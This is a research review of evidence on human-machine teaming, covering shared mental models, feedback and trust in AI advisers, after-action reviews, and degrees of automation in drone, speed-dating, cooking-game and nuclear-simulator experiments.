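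Suppose an operator and a planning program direct a drone together. The operator learned in training that the drone can fly in winds of up to 30 knots, and the program's database has the same figure. A technician has since fitted a heavier camera, which lowered the limit to 20 knots. In a 25-knot wind, the program proposes a flight and the operator approves it. Their models match on this point, but both are wrong. If one model had been up to date, the disagreement might have prompted someone to check.

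The same thing can happen across a set of facts. Suppose both partners need to know ten facts about equipment and roles, each with several possible answers, and each partner is right about eight.

| Pair | Accuracy of each partner | Facts on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both make the same two errors | 80% | 10 of 10 |
| Each makes two different errors | 80% | 6 of 10 |

The pair with different errors may coordinate less smoothly, but its four disagreements could expose its mistakes, whereas the pair with the same errors has no disagreements to expose them.

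Researchers often measure mental models in people by asking each team member to rate how closely pairs of concepts, such as wind speed and battery life, are related. Software turns each member's ratings into a network. The overlap between two members' networks shows how similar their models are, and comparing a member's network with an expert's shows how accurate it is. Other studies ask members whether they understand one another. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), a meta-analysis of 23 studies, found that every kind of measure predicted a team's performance, but only measures of how people organise their knowledge predicted how well the team worked together.

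### What studies of human teams found

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010). It combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 teams and about 18,000 people, but none of the teams included a machine teammate.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus examined how team cognition relates to performance and to teamwork process (how members plan, coordinate and help one another). Team cognition includes both shared mental models and transactive memory, which is knowledge of who knows what.

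| What researchers measured | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All team cognition | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Transactive memory | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Shared mental models | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Similarity of models | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of models | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The rows draw on overlapping but different sets of studies, so the figures for similarity and accuracy do not average to the figure for shared mental models. The overall figures of 0.43 and 0.38 overstate the evidence for shared mental models because they include transactive memory, which had stronger correlations.

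A correlation of 0.32 is moderate. If both measures follow bell curves, about 60% of teams with above-average shared mental models would also perform above average, compared with 50% if there were no relation. The correlation was 0.28 before correction for measurement error. It was 0.26 when researchers used objective results such as simulation scores, and 0.42 when someone rated the team. Raters may give a team a better mark simply because they see that its members understand one another.

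The correlation with performance was 0.25 for action teams and 0.40 for teams that mainly make decisions. Action teams include military combat teams and are probably the closest to a drone crew.

The similarity and accuracy of team members' mental models predicted performance about equally well, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The two are hard to separate in practice because members who all know the truth necessarily agree. The meta-analysis therefore gives little guidance on what to do about a team that agrees on something false.

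It also does not establish that shared models improve performance. Many of the studies were not experiments, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say they did not address causes. Members who already work well together may come to understand one another better as a result. The correlation with performance was nearly the same in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32), but researchers can vary something else in an experiment, such as stress or training, and only measure the mental model.

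Later meta-analyses support the general association. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) added newer studies and found that shared mental models now predicted performance better than transactive memory did, although transactive memory still predicted process better. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) combined 107 studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance, ranging from 0.22 to 0.42 across kinds of team.

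Niler and colleagues argue that team cognition matters most when little else keeps a team working together. When one member clearly has the final say, for example, authority can partly replace common understanding. The person has the final say in many human-machine teams, which suggests a weaker benefit. But members of a drone crew may work far apart, and the relationship was stronger in dispersed teams. Results from human teams therefore justify testing shared models with machines, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much the models would help.

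### Mixed teams in an emergency simulation

Direct evidence on machines is scarce. *Let's Think Together!* (Schelble and colleagues, 2022), one of the more relevant experiments, studied teams of three in NeoCITIES, a simulation where teams allocate limited emergency resources under time pressure. Some teams were all human, and others had one or two AI members.

Communication helped team cognition develop in both all-human and human-AI teams, and human-AI teams benefited particularly from messages about actions and from explicitly shared goals. People in human-AI teams trusted their AI teammates less and perceived less shared understanding within the team. The measured similarity of mental models in those teams was inconsistent.

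Schelble and colleagues varied team composition and measured the resulting mental models, so their experiment cannot show what effect a better shared model would have. Similarity scores are also harder to interpret in mixed teams. In a team of one person and two AI members, any score depends on how researchers represent the AI members' mental models.

*I See You*, another experiment with NeoCITIES, tested whether a design could produce a shared mental model by giving teams either a little or a lot of spatial information. With more information, mental models tended to be more similar in mixed teams and less similar in all-human teams. The difference in effect between the two kinds of team was statistically significant, but the effect within each kind was inconclusive.

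People's impressions of shared understanding may be a poor guide to team performance. In a similar emergency simulation, *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) found that perceived team cognition did not predict how well teams performed. Mixed teams did better than all-human teams, and AI-only teams did best, most likely because the AI was good at the task. If so, a mixed team could score well with a poor shared model, and comparing mixed and all-human teams would not show what the shared model contributed.

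### When only the person's side counts

In a 2018 study by Hanna and Richards, participants and a virtual scientist called Charlie took turns building a fence around an animal. Participants who reported a better shared understanding with Charlie also reported more trust. Trust correlated with commitment to the task, which in turn correlated with performance.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022), in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, point out that these measures relied on participants' self-reports. Someone who enjoyed the game may have rated everything about it highly. The correlations also come from fewer than 20 schoolchildren. Hanna and Richards did not vary the shared model, and a participant's feeling of being understood does not measure what Charlie's program had stored.

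Srivastava and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 90 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a "Mission Computer". Everyone saw charts of the proposed flight path. Some participants also saw background information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of those had to answer questions about it. Before participants saw the computer's verdict on the flight path, the judgments of those with the background information matched it about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with about 60% to 85% for those without.

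The researchers used this agreement as a crude measure of shared awareness, which they regard as part of a shared mental model. But they scripted the computer's answers to be correct every time. Anyone who judged a landing correctly therefore agreed with the computer, so the experiment cannot separate similarity from accuracy. It shows that people make better first judgements when they have more relevant information, which would also be true if they were working without a computer.

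The background information did not significantly improve final decisions either. After participants saw the computer's advice, agreement was about 90% regardless of what they had known beforehand. Those without the information changed their minds more often, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. But the computer was never wrong, so switching to its answer was the right decision.

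### Robots that share a database

Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, ran a stronger test because they varied the robots' knowledge. They randomly assigned 36 people to work with two robots that either shared a knowledge store or had separate ones.

Each participant played an astronaut in a virtual spacecraft with three wings and 72 fuel tubes. The main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover reported them, one a minute. Meanwhile, tubes kept getting damaged. Only the participant could shut off a tube, and only a robot could then repair it. The robots patrolled by themselves, went to the most damaged tube they knew of and asked the participant to shut it off if necessary. They could talk to the participant but not to each other, so without the shared store, neither could use what the other had found.

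Teams whose robots shared their knowledge performed significantly better. Because the researchers manipulated this sharing and assigned people at random, the result is good evidence that sharing caused the improvement.

However, the robots shared the model only with each other, not with the participant. The model recorded what each robot could do and was doing, the state of the tubes, and that the participant outranked the robots. It did not represent the participant's knowledge or goals. It could show that a robot was on its way to a tube, but not that the participant was busy with the map. The experiment supports sharing a model among robots that work for the same person, but it does not show whether a team does better when person and robot understand each other.

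Gervits and colleagues describe an earlier system that came closer to this. Its robot inferred a human partner's plan and used that plan to choose its own actions. The developers tested the system with a simulated person, so the test doesn't show how people would respond.

Recent work adds some evidence but doesn't fill this gap. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) studied a person working with two AI agents whose models were either compatible or incompatible. Incompatible models caused conflict between the agents and made their joint work worse. The study also examined the person's model of the agents, which is different from the agents having a model of the person. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of XSynth, a system that uses generative AI to turn each person's understanding into a diagram and combine the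 diagrams. Ten design teams reported a stronger shared model, but the model was shared among people, with the AI as a tool.

### Whether a machine can share a model

The concept suits machines better than people in one respect, because researchers can read a robot's knowledge directly and robots can copy it from each other exactly, whereas people can only describe theirs. *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams*, by Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017), sets out how a machine could represent goals, roles, abilities and beliefs. The robots on the spacecraft used this framework, and one of their rules was that a robot must accept a command from someone who outranks it if the robot is free to carry it out. A researcher can read that rule and check whether the participant also expects the robot to obey.

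The objection is that in much of the research "shared" is only a metaphor. Lindley and colleagues note that modelling is often one-sided, with the person learning about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. A study that measures only the person's side measures how well they understand the machine, which is useful but can miss serious problems. For example, an operator may predict a planning program perfectly and still receive two urgent requests at once, because the program doesn't represent the operator's workload.

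Newer AI agents weaken this objection but create another difficulty. Lou and colleagues observe that such agents store their users' preferences and infer their intentions, so there is now something on the machine's side to compare. But updates, new tools and accumulated memories can change how an agent behaves without the user noticing. This argument is theoretical, though it fits what happened to some players in the assembly-line game after Marvin's update. Agents built on language models are also harder to inspect, because much of what they draw on is not written as readable rules.

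The term "shared mental model" is most useful when researchers can examine both the person's model and the machine's, as they can for equipment limits, goals and roles. When they have measured only the person's, "the user's model of the machine" is more accurate.

### Weak evidence for both links

There is little evidence on how to produce a mental model shared by a person and a machine. Engineers can easily give two robots the same database, but that does not give a person the same knowledge. Extra spatial information had inconclusive effects on how similar mental models were in mixed human-machine teams, and extra background on the Mars landing only brought people closer to a script.

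The evidence linking shared mental models to performance is also thin. It consists of correlational studies of human teams and one experiment in which robots shared a model with each other. None of these studies varied the knowledge a person and a machine shared and then measured their performance together.

*Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, takes a more promising approach by varying how correct the task model is and how complete the team model is. In a simple version based on the drone example, researchers could give the correct wind limit to both the operator and the program, to only one of them, or to neither, leaving both with the same outdated figure. If similarity itself helps, teams with the same wrong figure should coordinate better than teams with different figures, even if they lose more drones.

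## Use of feedback

Feedback use means that people or machines change what they do because of earlier results or a partner's corrections. For example, a team with the wrong wind limit for its drones may discover the error when one fails to return. The loss is useful only if someone connects it with the limit and then acts differently.

The word "feedback" covers three practices. Suppose an operator and a planning program decide before each flight whether the wind is safe. A technician has fitted a heavier camera, but the program still uses the old 30-knot limit.

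- Results shown to the person: after each flight, the operator learns whether the drone completed its mission. After several failures, the operator starts rejecting the program's advice on windy days.
- Corrections to the machine: the operator marks a proposed flight as unsafe, and the program stops proposing flights in that much wind.
- Joint review: at the end of the week, the operator and the technician go through the flights with the program's log. They find the outdated figure and agree that the technician will enter equipment changes from now on.

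Each of these can happen without the others. An operator who learns from results may correctly overrule the program while it keeps giving the same bad advice. Correcting the program improves its advice on wind but may teach the operator nothing about its other faults. The review may change only the technician's routine. So an experiment that shows people their results is little help in predicting what corrections or a review would achieve.

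### Feedback can lower performance

Feedback does not always help. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 effect sizes from studies that gave people information about their performance. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41), but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Chance differences between samples could not explain this. Kluger and DeNisi later reported that news of failure and news of success did not differ in average effect, so a designer cannot avoid the harm just by reporting successes.

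These studies covered feedback on people's own work, so their average of 0.41 does not predict how much an operator would gain from learning how well a program performed. The studies still show why researchers should test each form of feedback and report how often it does harm.

### Showing people whether the machine was right

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 online participants. Participants predicted how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone. Then they saw the predictions of a program that was about 79% accurate, and they could revise their own.

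The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, a chart of the factors that mattered most to the program overall, or a chart of the factors behind each prediction. Some participants in each group also learned, after each couple, whether that couple had gone on a second date.

Feedback raised the weight participants gave to the program's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had no reliable effect. But the extra reliance made participants only slightly more accurate. Feedback reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by a non-significant 0.05 in the other.

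Ahn and colleagues attribute this gap to more extreme reactions. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the program's prediction of 60% and moves to 70% has overshot the advice. Feedback raised the share of predictions that overshot from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved in the opposite direction to the advice from 3% to 7%.

Moving away from the advice reduced accuracy, but the evidence that overshooting did so is weaker. Accuracy kept improving until participants moved about twice as far as the program's prediction implied. This is partly because error was measured as the distance between the prediction and what happened (0% or 100%). If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, a prediction of 70% has an average error of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while a prediction of 100% has an average error of 0.30. Exaggerated predictions therefore score well on this measure, although the formula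 for participants' pay did not reward them.

### Learning a track record

Feedback can clearly teach people whether an adviser is generally good or bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant built on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was right about all of the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others.

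In the paper's largest completed comparison of this kind, the researchers randomized whether each of 420 students was told the correct answer after each question. About half of the students had conversations with the assistant, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The fifth question was always one the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

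| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback were much more willing to follow the assistant with the good record than the other one, but the difference was not significant without feedback. The one-line hints persuaded fewer students but produced a similar pattern, so students may have learned how far to believe the assistant's answers without building rapport in conversation.

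However, the advice on the fifth question was always wrong. Feedback made students less likely to follow it when the assistant had a bad record, but apparently more likely to follow it when the assistant had a good record and was making its first error. Averaged across the two assistants, 44% of students gave up a correct answer with feedback and 43% without. Students could learn from the feedback how often the assistant was right, but not whether it was right this time. Similarly, an operator who has seen a program give good advice on 50 calm days may be too ready to follow it on the first windy one.

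This test was deliberately hard. In ordinary use, an adviser with a good record is usually right again, so following its advice usually helps. Real assistants are also rarely right or wrong every time, and a more mixed record would be harder to learn from.

Students noticed some signs of unreliability without feedback. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, 128 students never learned the correct answers. They later rated the assistant that had given four wrong answers as making more errors than the one that had been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet each assistant had persuaded about nine in ten students on the final question, so noticing errors did not lead students to rely on the assistant less.

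### When the machine's reliability changes

People may find it harder to learn about a machine that changes gradually. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 online participants the blue-or-orange image task from Holland's earlier experiment. The aid's reliability again rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, but this time participants learned the right answer after every image. They rated their trust after every ten images.

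Trust did not follow reliability as Holland and Neyedli had expected it to. Participants who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Holland and Neyedli write at one point that trust decreased in both groups, but their analysis found no significant change in either group across the six blocks of images. Participants' accuracy still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggests that they kept relying on it.

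Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because trust had sometimes fallen over time in earlier research without feedback. Their experiment cannot establish this, since every participant received feedback. The result shows that even frequent, immediate and accurate feedback may not be enough for people to adjust their trust to match changes in a machine.

The students in Jones's experiments may have responded differently because they had a larger difference to notice. An assistant that is right four times out of four is easy to distinguish from one that is always wrong, but an aid that slips from 80% to 70% accuracy only drops from 40 right answers to 35 in a block of 50. The two studies also measured different things, since Jones and colleagues recorded whether people followed advice, while Holland and Neyedli asked participants how much they trusted the aid.

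### Whether feedback improves appropriate reliance

Showing people a machine's past results does not necessarily help them tell its good advice from its bad advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make high-stakes decisions with an AI. A visual display of the AI's past performance slightly worsened the match between people's reliance on the AI and its correctness, though the difference was not statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence in its answers improved the match.

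Feedback might work better when people also see the machine's reasons, because they can then learn which reasons tend to go with errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis of Vaccaro's 74 papers, offers some support. When participants saw explanations but got no feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the average effect was +0.30, although its interval included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

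This pattern is suggestive, but only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them randomly varied whether participants received it. Ahn and colleagues did vary both feedback and explanations, and found no sign that either worked better with the other. But their participants had only ten scored cases to learn from, so a longer experiment might find a benefit.

### When results are delayed, rare or noisy

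In most of these experiments, participants learned the right answer immediately, and it was beyond dispute. Jones and colleagues point out that people seldom get such clear feedback outside the laboratory. Financial or dietary advice may take years to prove right or wrong, a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice behind it, and a political or historical question may never be settled.

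Delay makes it hard to connect a result with the advice that caused it. If strong winds slowly weaken a rotor arm, it may break weeks later on a calm day. The operator could then blame the most recent advice instead of the earlier flights.

Noise is a problem because luck can make advice look better or worse than it is. Suppose one program is right on 80% of flights and another on 60%. Over ten flights, the better program has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, and the worse one has a 17% chance of getting eight or more right. An operator who judges them on so few flights could prefer the worse program.

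People may also react too strongly to one bad result. In the speed-dating experiments, participants who received feedback gave the program's advice less weight on the next couple when following it had made their last prediction worse. Their next predictions also tended to be less accurate. The program predicted better than most participants on average, so a single error was a poor reason to abandon it. This analysis was exploratory, but it illustrates how accurate feedback can lead people to the wrong conclusion.

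Operators may never see rare errors. If a program makes a dangerous mistake once in 500 flights, an operator who flies with it 100 times has an 82% chance of never seeing one, so a perfect record over those flights is weak evidence that the program is safe.

Results can also be selective, because operators see only the results of the actions they take. In a made-up example, a program gives advice on 100 windy mornings. It recommends flying on 60 of them, and 54 of those flights succeed. It recommends staying on the ground on the other 40, although 20 of those flights would have been safe. An operator who follows all the advice sees that the program was right on 54 of 60 flights, or 90%. Its accuracy across all 100 mornings was 74%, because half of its warnings were needless, but the operator never finds this out because cancelled flights have no results.

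Simulators and recorded cases can reduce these problems. An operator could practise on past flights for which engineers have worked out the right decision, including rare failures and flights that should not have taken off. The operator would see results immediately for every kind of advice. The practice cases would still have to resemble the conditions in which the team will fly.

### Machines that adapt to their partners

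Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If users prefer the resulting model, the ratings have improved it before it joins a team. A machine can also change in response to its own partner during a task, but only experiments on that kind of change can show whether it helps the pair.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent of this kind in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. A person and an agent could make any of three salads, but each salad needed ingredients from both sides of the kitchen. They could not talk, so they had to settle on the same recipe by watching each other over repeated attempts.

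Adapting to a person is hard for an agent because the person adapts too. If the person starts on a tomato salad and the agent on a lettuce salad, each may switch to the other's choice on the next attempt, so their choices still differ. Training two agents together does not solve the problem, because they tend to develop habits that work only with each other.

Biswas and colleagues therefore trained their agent in stages. They first trained a set of agents to adapt to simple partners that followed fixed, hand-written strategies. They then froze what these agents had learned and trained the main agent with them. The frozen agents could still respond to their partner's behaviour during a game but could not learn new habits, so the main agent had no opportunity to develop private signals with them. The main agent learned when to wait for its partner and when to take the lead.

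In a study with 25 people, those paired with this agent succeeded more often than those paired with another adaptive agent. This agent adjusted within a round of play, and participants found it more responsive.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams scored higher with an agent that adapted to its partner's strategy than with either of two others. The researchers limited the agents' speed to that of an average player, so faster play does not explain the result.

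Both experiments measured joint performance with real people, which makes them more useful than tests between simulated partners. But the agents also differed in their training, so the better ones may have been more skilful as well as more adaptive. Comparing an agent with a copy of itself that stops adapting after the first few minutes would separate the effects of skill and adaptation.

Experiments on other kinds of mutual adaptation can be very small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the field, lists one in which seven people used an interface that decodes muscle signals and another in which ten people used a body-machine interface. Both are also closer to learning to use a device than to working with a teammate.

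Adapting to behaviour is also different from accepting a correction. An agent in the kitchen can infer from a player's movements that the player wants tomatoes, but a planning program cannot infer from an operator's rejection of a flight that a technician has changed the camera. Even if the operator says that 25 knots is too windy, the program still needs to establish whether this applies to one flight, one drone or the whole fleet. The operator may also be mistaken, and a program that accepts a mistaken correction will get worse. The kitchen game, in which the player and agent try to choose the same salad, does not test how well a machine handles these problems.

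A program that changes after every correction could also repeatedly make its user's knowledge of it out of date. Players in the assembly-line game had to relearn Marvin's errors after an update. Telling users exactly what has changed might reduce this relearning, and an experiment could test this by giving two groups the same adaptive program and announcing its changes to only one.

### Reviewing the task together

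The US Army has used after-action reviews, also called debriefs, for decades, and hospitals and airlines have adopted them. Participants discuss a recent event, work out what happened and decide what to do differently. They have to find some of the lessons themselves, so a debrief in this sense is more than a report of results.

Studies of people suggest that debriefs improve performance. A 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples of individuals and teams, more than half of them medical, found an average improvement of d = 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. A typical debrief took about 18 minutes. A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found an average improvement of d = 0.79.

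The 2013 meta-analysis reports a 25% improvement, based on an effect size of 0.67. This means that the average person or team with a debrief would do better than about 75% of those without one, not that a crew would find 25% more targets.

Many of the studies did not assign participants at random, and 29 of the 46 samples compared the same people or teams before and after, so some of their improvement could have come from practice. But the 17 samples with a separate comparison group had a similar average effect (0.72), so practice probably doesn't explain most of it. The type of performance measure made a bigger difference, with an average effect of 1.07 when someone rated performance and 0.58 when researchers used objective measures.

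The estimate most relevant to teams is also uncertain. In ten samples, teams reviewed their work together and were measured on their performance as a team. The average effect was 1.20, but it fell to 0.55 without two of the unusually large results. Both averages are higher than the 0.41 that Kluger and DeNisi found for feedback in general, but the studies covered different tasks, so the difference does not show that a debrief works better than simply reporting results.

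Machines have seldom played much part in these discussions. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* examined 91 studies and found that technology was common but mostly served as an aid, usually during the task under review. A flight simulator, for example, helps people practise and discuss a flight but does not have to act on the lesson.

When a machine is a member of the team, its log can be more exact than anyone's memory. The operator and technician could use it to see which wind limit the program applied on every flight. Once they find the error, someone still has to change the database, or the program has to turn the discussion into a rule that it applies on the next flight. A language-model agent could join the discussion and summarize it sensibly, then repeat the mistake because it never retrieved the summary.

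A fair trial would randomly assign operators and their programs to either a joint review or the same amount of extra practice, then measure their performance on the next missions. A third group could hold the review but leave the program unchanged. If this group improved as much as the one whose program was changed, the benefit of the review would come from what the people had learned.

### Grades for the three uses

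The production link is whether feedback changes what the person or machine does, and the performance link is whether those changes improve joint results.

| Use of feedback | Production link | Performance link |
|---|---|---|
| Results shown to the person | Conditional | Thin |
| Adaptation or correction of the machine | Thin | Thin |
| Joint review | Thin | Thin |

People change how much they rely on a machine when results are prompt and clear and the machine's track record is easy to recognise. In the speed-dating experiments, the improvement in accuracy was small and was statistically significant in only one. The main evidence comes from students and online workers.

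The grades for adaptation are based on short games in which the agent responded to its partner's behaviour, which provide little evidence about explicit corrections. Joint review has the best evidence of the three in human teams, including professional ones. It is still graded thin because that evidence comes from teams of people, who can all take part in the discussion and act on what they learn.

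## Adjustable autonomy and human control

Directability is the person's ability to redirect or stop the machine, and some published criteria sets require it. For example, an operator who sees a drone heading into a storm has to change the current mission, while feedback can improve the team's next one. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, which affects how much the person still has to do. Under adjustable autonomy, this division of control can change during the task.

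### How much the machine does

Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, distinguishes the type of automation, meaning the part of a person's information processing it supports, from its level, meaning how far control lies with the machine. The usual scheme has four types, which follow the stages of a task. A drone program could:

- gather camera images and weather reports
- work out that the wind at the north gate is too strong for Drone 1
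- choose Drone 2 instead
- send Drone 2 to the gate.

The program can do each of these at a low or a high level. When choosing a drone, it might suggest one and wait, send one if the operator approves, send one unless the operator vetoes it within ten seconds, or send one and report afterwards. The degree of automation rises when the program takes on later stages or works at a higher level. This ranking is only rough, because it is not clear whether a program that does all the analysis but never recommends a drone is more or less automated than one that does a little analysis and suggests a drone.

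### Who changes the division of control

Researchers call automation adaptable if the person decides when to change the division of control, and adaptive if the machine does.

| Change | What the person must notice | What the person must do in time |
|---|---|---|
| Person changes the level | That the present division no longer suits the situation | Choose a new level and set it, while keeping up with other work |
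| Machine takes over a task | That the machine now has the task | Stop doing it, or take it back if the machine is wrong |
| Machine hands back a task | That the task is now the person's | Understand the situation and take control |

Adaptable control gives the operator the extra work of changing the level of autonomy. An operator dealing with four drones and a fuel warning would gain most from handing a drone over to the program, but has the least time to do it. An adaptive program can change the level without being asked, but the operator may not notice. If the program hands back Drone 3 and the operator overlooks the message, nobody is flying that drone.

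### The trade-off between routine work and failures

More automation should help while it works and hurt when it fails, because a person who has been doing less is less ready to take over. Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, which covered 18 studies.

Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and by result. They counted a difference in results only if it was statistically significant. They scored the match between the two rankings from +1, if the result always rises with automation, to −1, if it always falls.

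| Result | Studies | Average match with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance is well supported, but the losses of awareness and of performance after a breakdown are less certain. The tests were one-sided, so they checked only for effects in the predicted direction. Neither loss would have reached the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. Individual studies also disagreed about awareness. Five found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found more awareness.

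Onnasch's team concluded that the damage is most likely when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six studies that crossed this boundary, more automation was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The study-by-study results show that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The conclusion is still plausible, because people who choose each action themselves have to keep following the situation.

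Even if the trade-off is real, it doesn't follow that less automation is better. In a made-up example, operators with a modest degree of automation succeed in 90% of missions when it works and 70% when it fails. With a high degree, they succeed in 96% and 30%. If f is the share of missions in which the automation fails, the two do equally well when:

6 × (1 − f) = 40 × f

This gives f = 13%, so the high degree of automation is better on average unless it fails in more than about one mission in eight. The choice depends heavily on how bad the failures are. If each mission lost after a failure did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary lost mission, the break-even point would fall to about one mission in 670. A 2021 presentation to the National Academies recommended a lower degree of automation as one way to keep people ready to take over, but noted that this also reduces the benefits of automation.

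### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 studies tested students, and only three tested experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the trade-off on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Crews followed a procedure for testing the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. During the test, one relief valve stuck open, so the computer could not go on to its next step and the crew had to find another way to close off the valve. Later disturbances in the plant exposed the same fault again.

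More automation did not significantly worsen the crews' handling of the fault or reduce their workload. Their measured awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the effect to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections in 2020:

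- The valve failed, but the computer support did not. It never suggested a wrong step or stopped reporting, so crews never had to cope without an aid they had come to depend on.
- The awareness measure asked how important various plant readings were, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
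- With eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on performance.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the fourth objection, they added data from two more test scenarios. The larger analysis had a calculated 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and it again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. This largely answers the complaint about sample size. The crews' ratings are harder to interpret because they may reflect unfamiliarity with new software as well as real difficulty.

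The first objection is the most important, but it depends on what counts as a failure of automation. The computer's software worked as designed throughout, as did the software in the 737 MAX crashes, which acted on false readings from a faulty sensor. From the crew's point of view, automation has failed if it can't do what they need, whatever the cause. But a computer that visibly stops at a stuck valve draws attention to the problem, while one that recommends a wrong step without indicating any uncertainty may conceal it. The experiment is good evidence about visible stops but hardly any evidence about wrong recommendations.

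### What carries over from the laboratory

The student experiments and the nuclear experiment differ in several ways at once. The students had usually learned the task and the automation shortly before the experiment, and then lost the automation completely. The crews had years of training on the plant, worked together and kept their computer support. Expertise may protect people from the lumberjack effect, or the effect may appear only when the aid itself fails. Neither set of experiments can separate these explanations.

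Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on simple ones cannot reliably predict performance in complex ones. They prefer to base design principles on observations in realistic settings. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that every plant or cockpit will show the laboratory pattern. The same caution applies to their own result, which comes from one procedure in one kind of plant and may not carry over to pilots or drone crews. Metzger and Parasuraman also found no effect of the degree of automation in their air traffic control study, one of the three expert studies in the meta-analysis. Their finding gives the doubts about the lumberjack effect some support beyond nuclear power.

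A better test would give licensed crews an aid that works for many sessions and then recommends a wrong step without warning. Researchers would ask the crews about the actual state of the plant just before the wrong recommendation, and would compare several degrees of automation. Until someone runs this test, the size of the trade-off in skilled work is unknown, but designers of systems that could fail catastrophically have good reason to plan for it.

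### One person and four agents

The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Summer Rebensky and colleagues, shows how people use their control when they have to monitor several machines. The analysis covered 41 participants, more than half of whom had never used a drone. In each five-minute mission, four drones photographed people on the ground, and the participant had to make sure the map correctly marked each person as friendly, neutral or enemy. The participant then chose a route for a convoy.

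Under manual control, the drones only found the targets. With advice, they also suggested a label. Under consent, they filled in the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it. Under veto, they labelled and filed the target themselves, and the participant could review it afterwards.

| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
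| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets and reported less workload under consent and veto than under manual control or advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on either measure. Advice brought almost no benefit over manual control, apparently because participants still had to examine every picture and enter every label.

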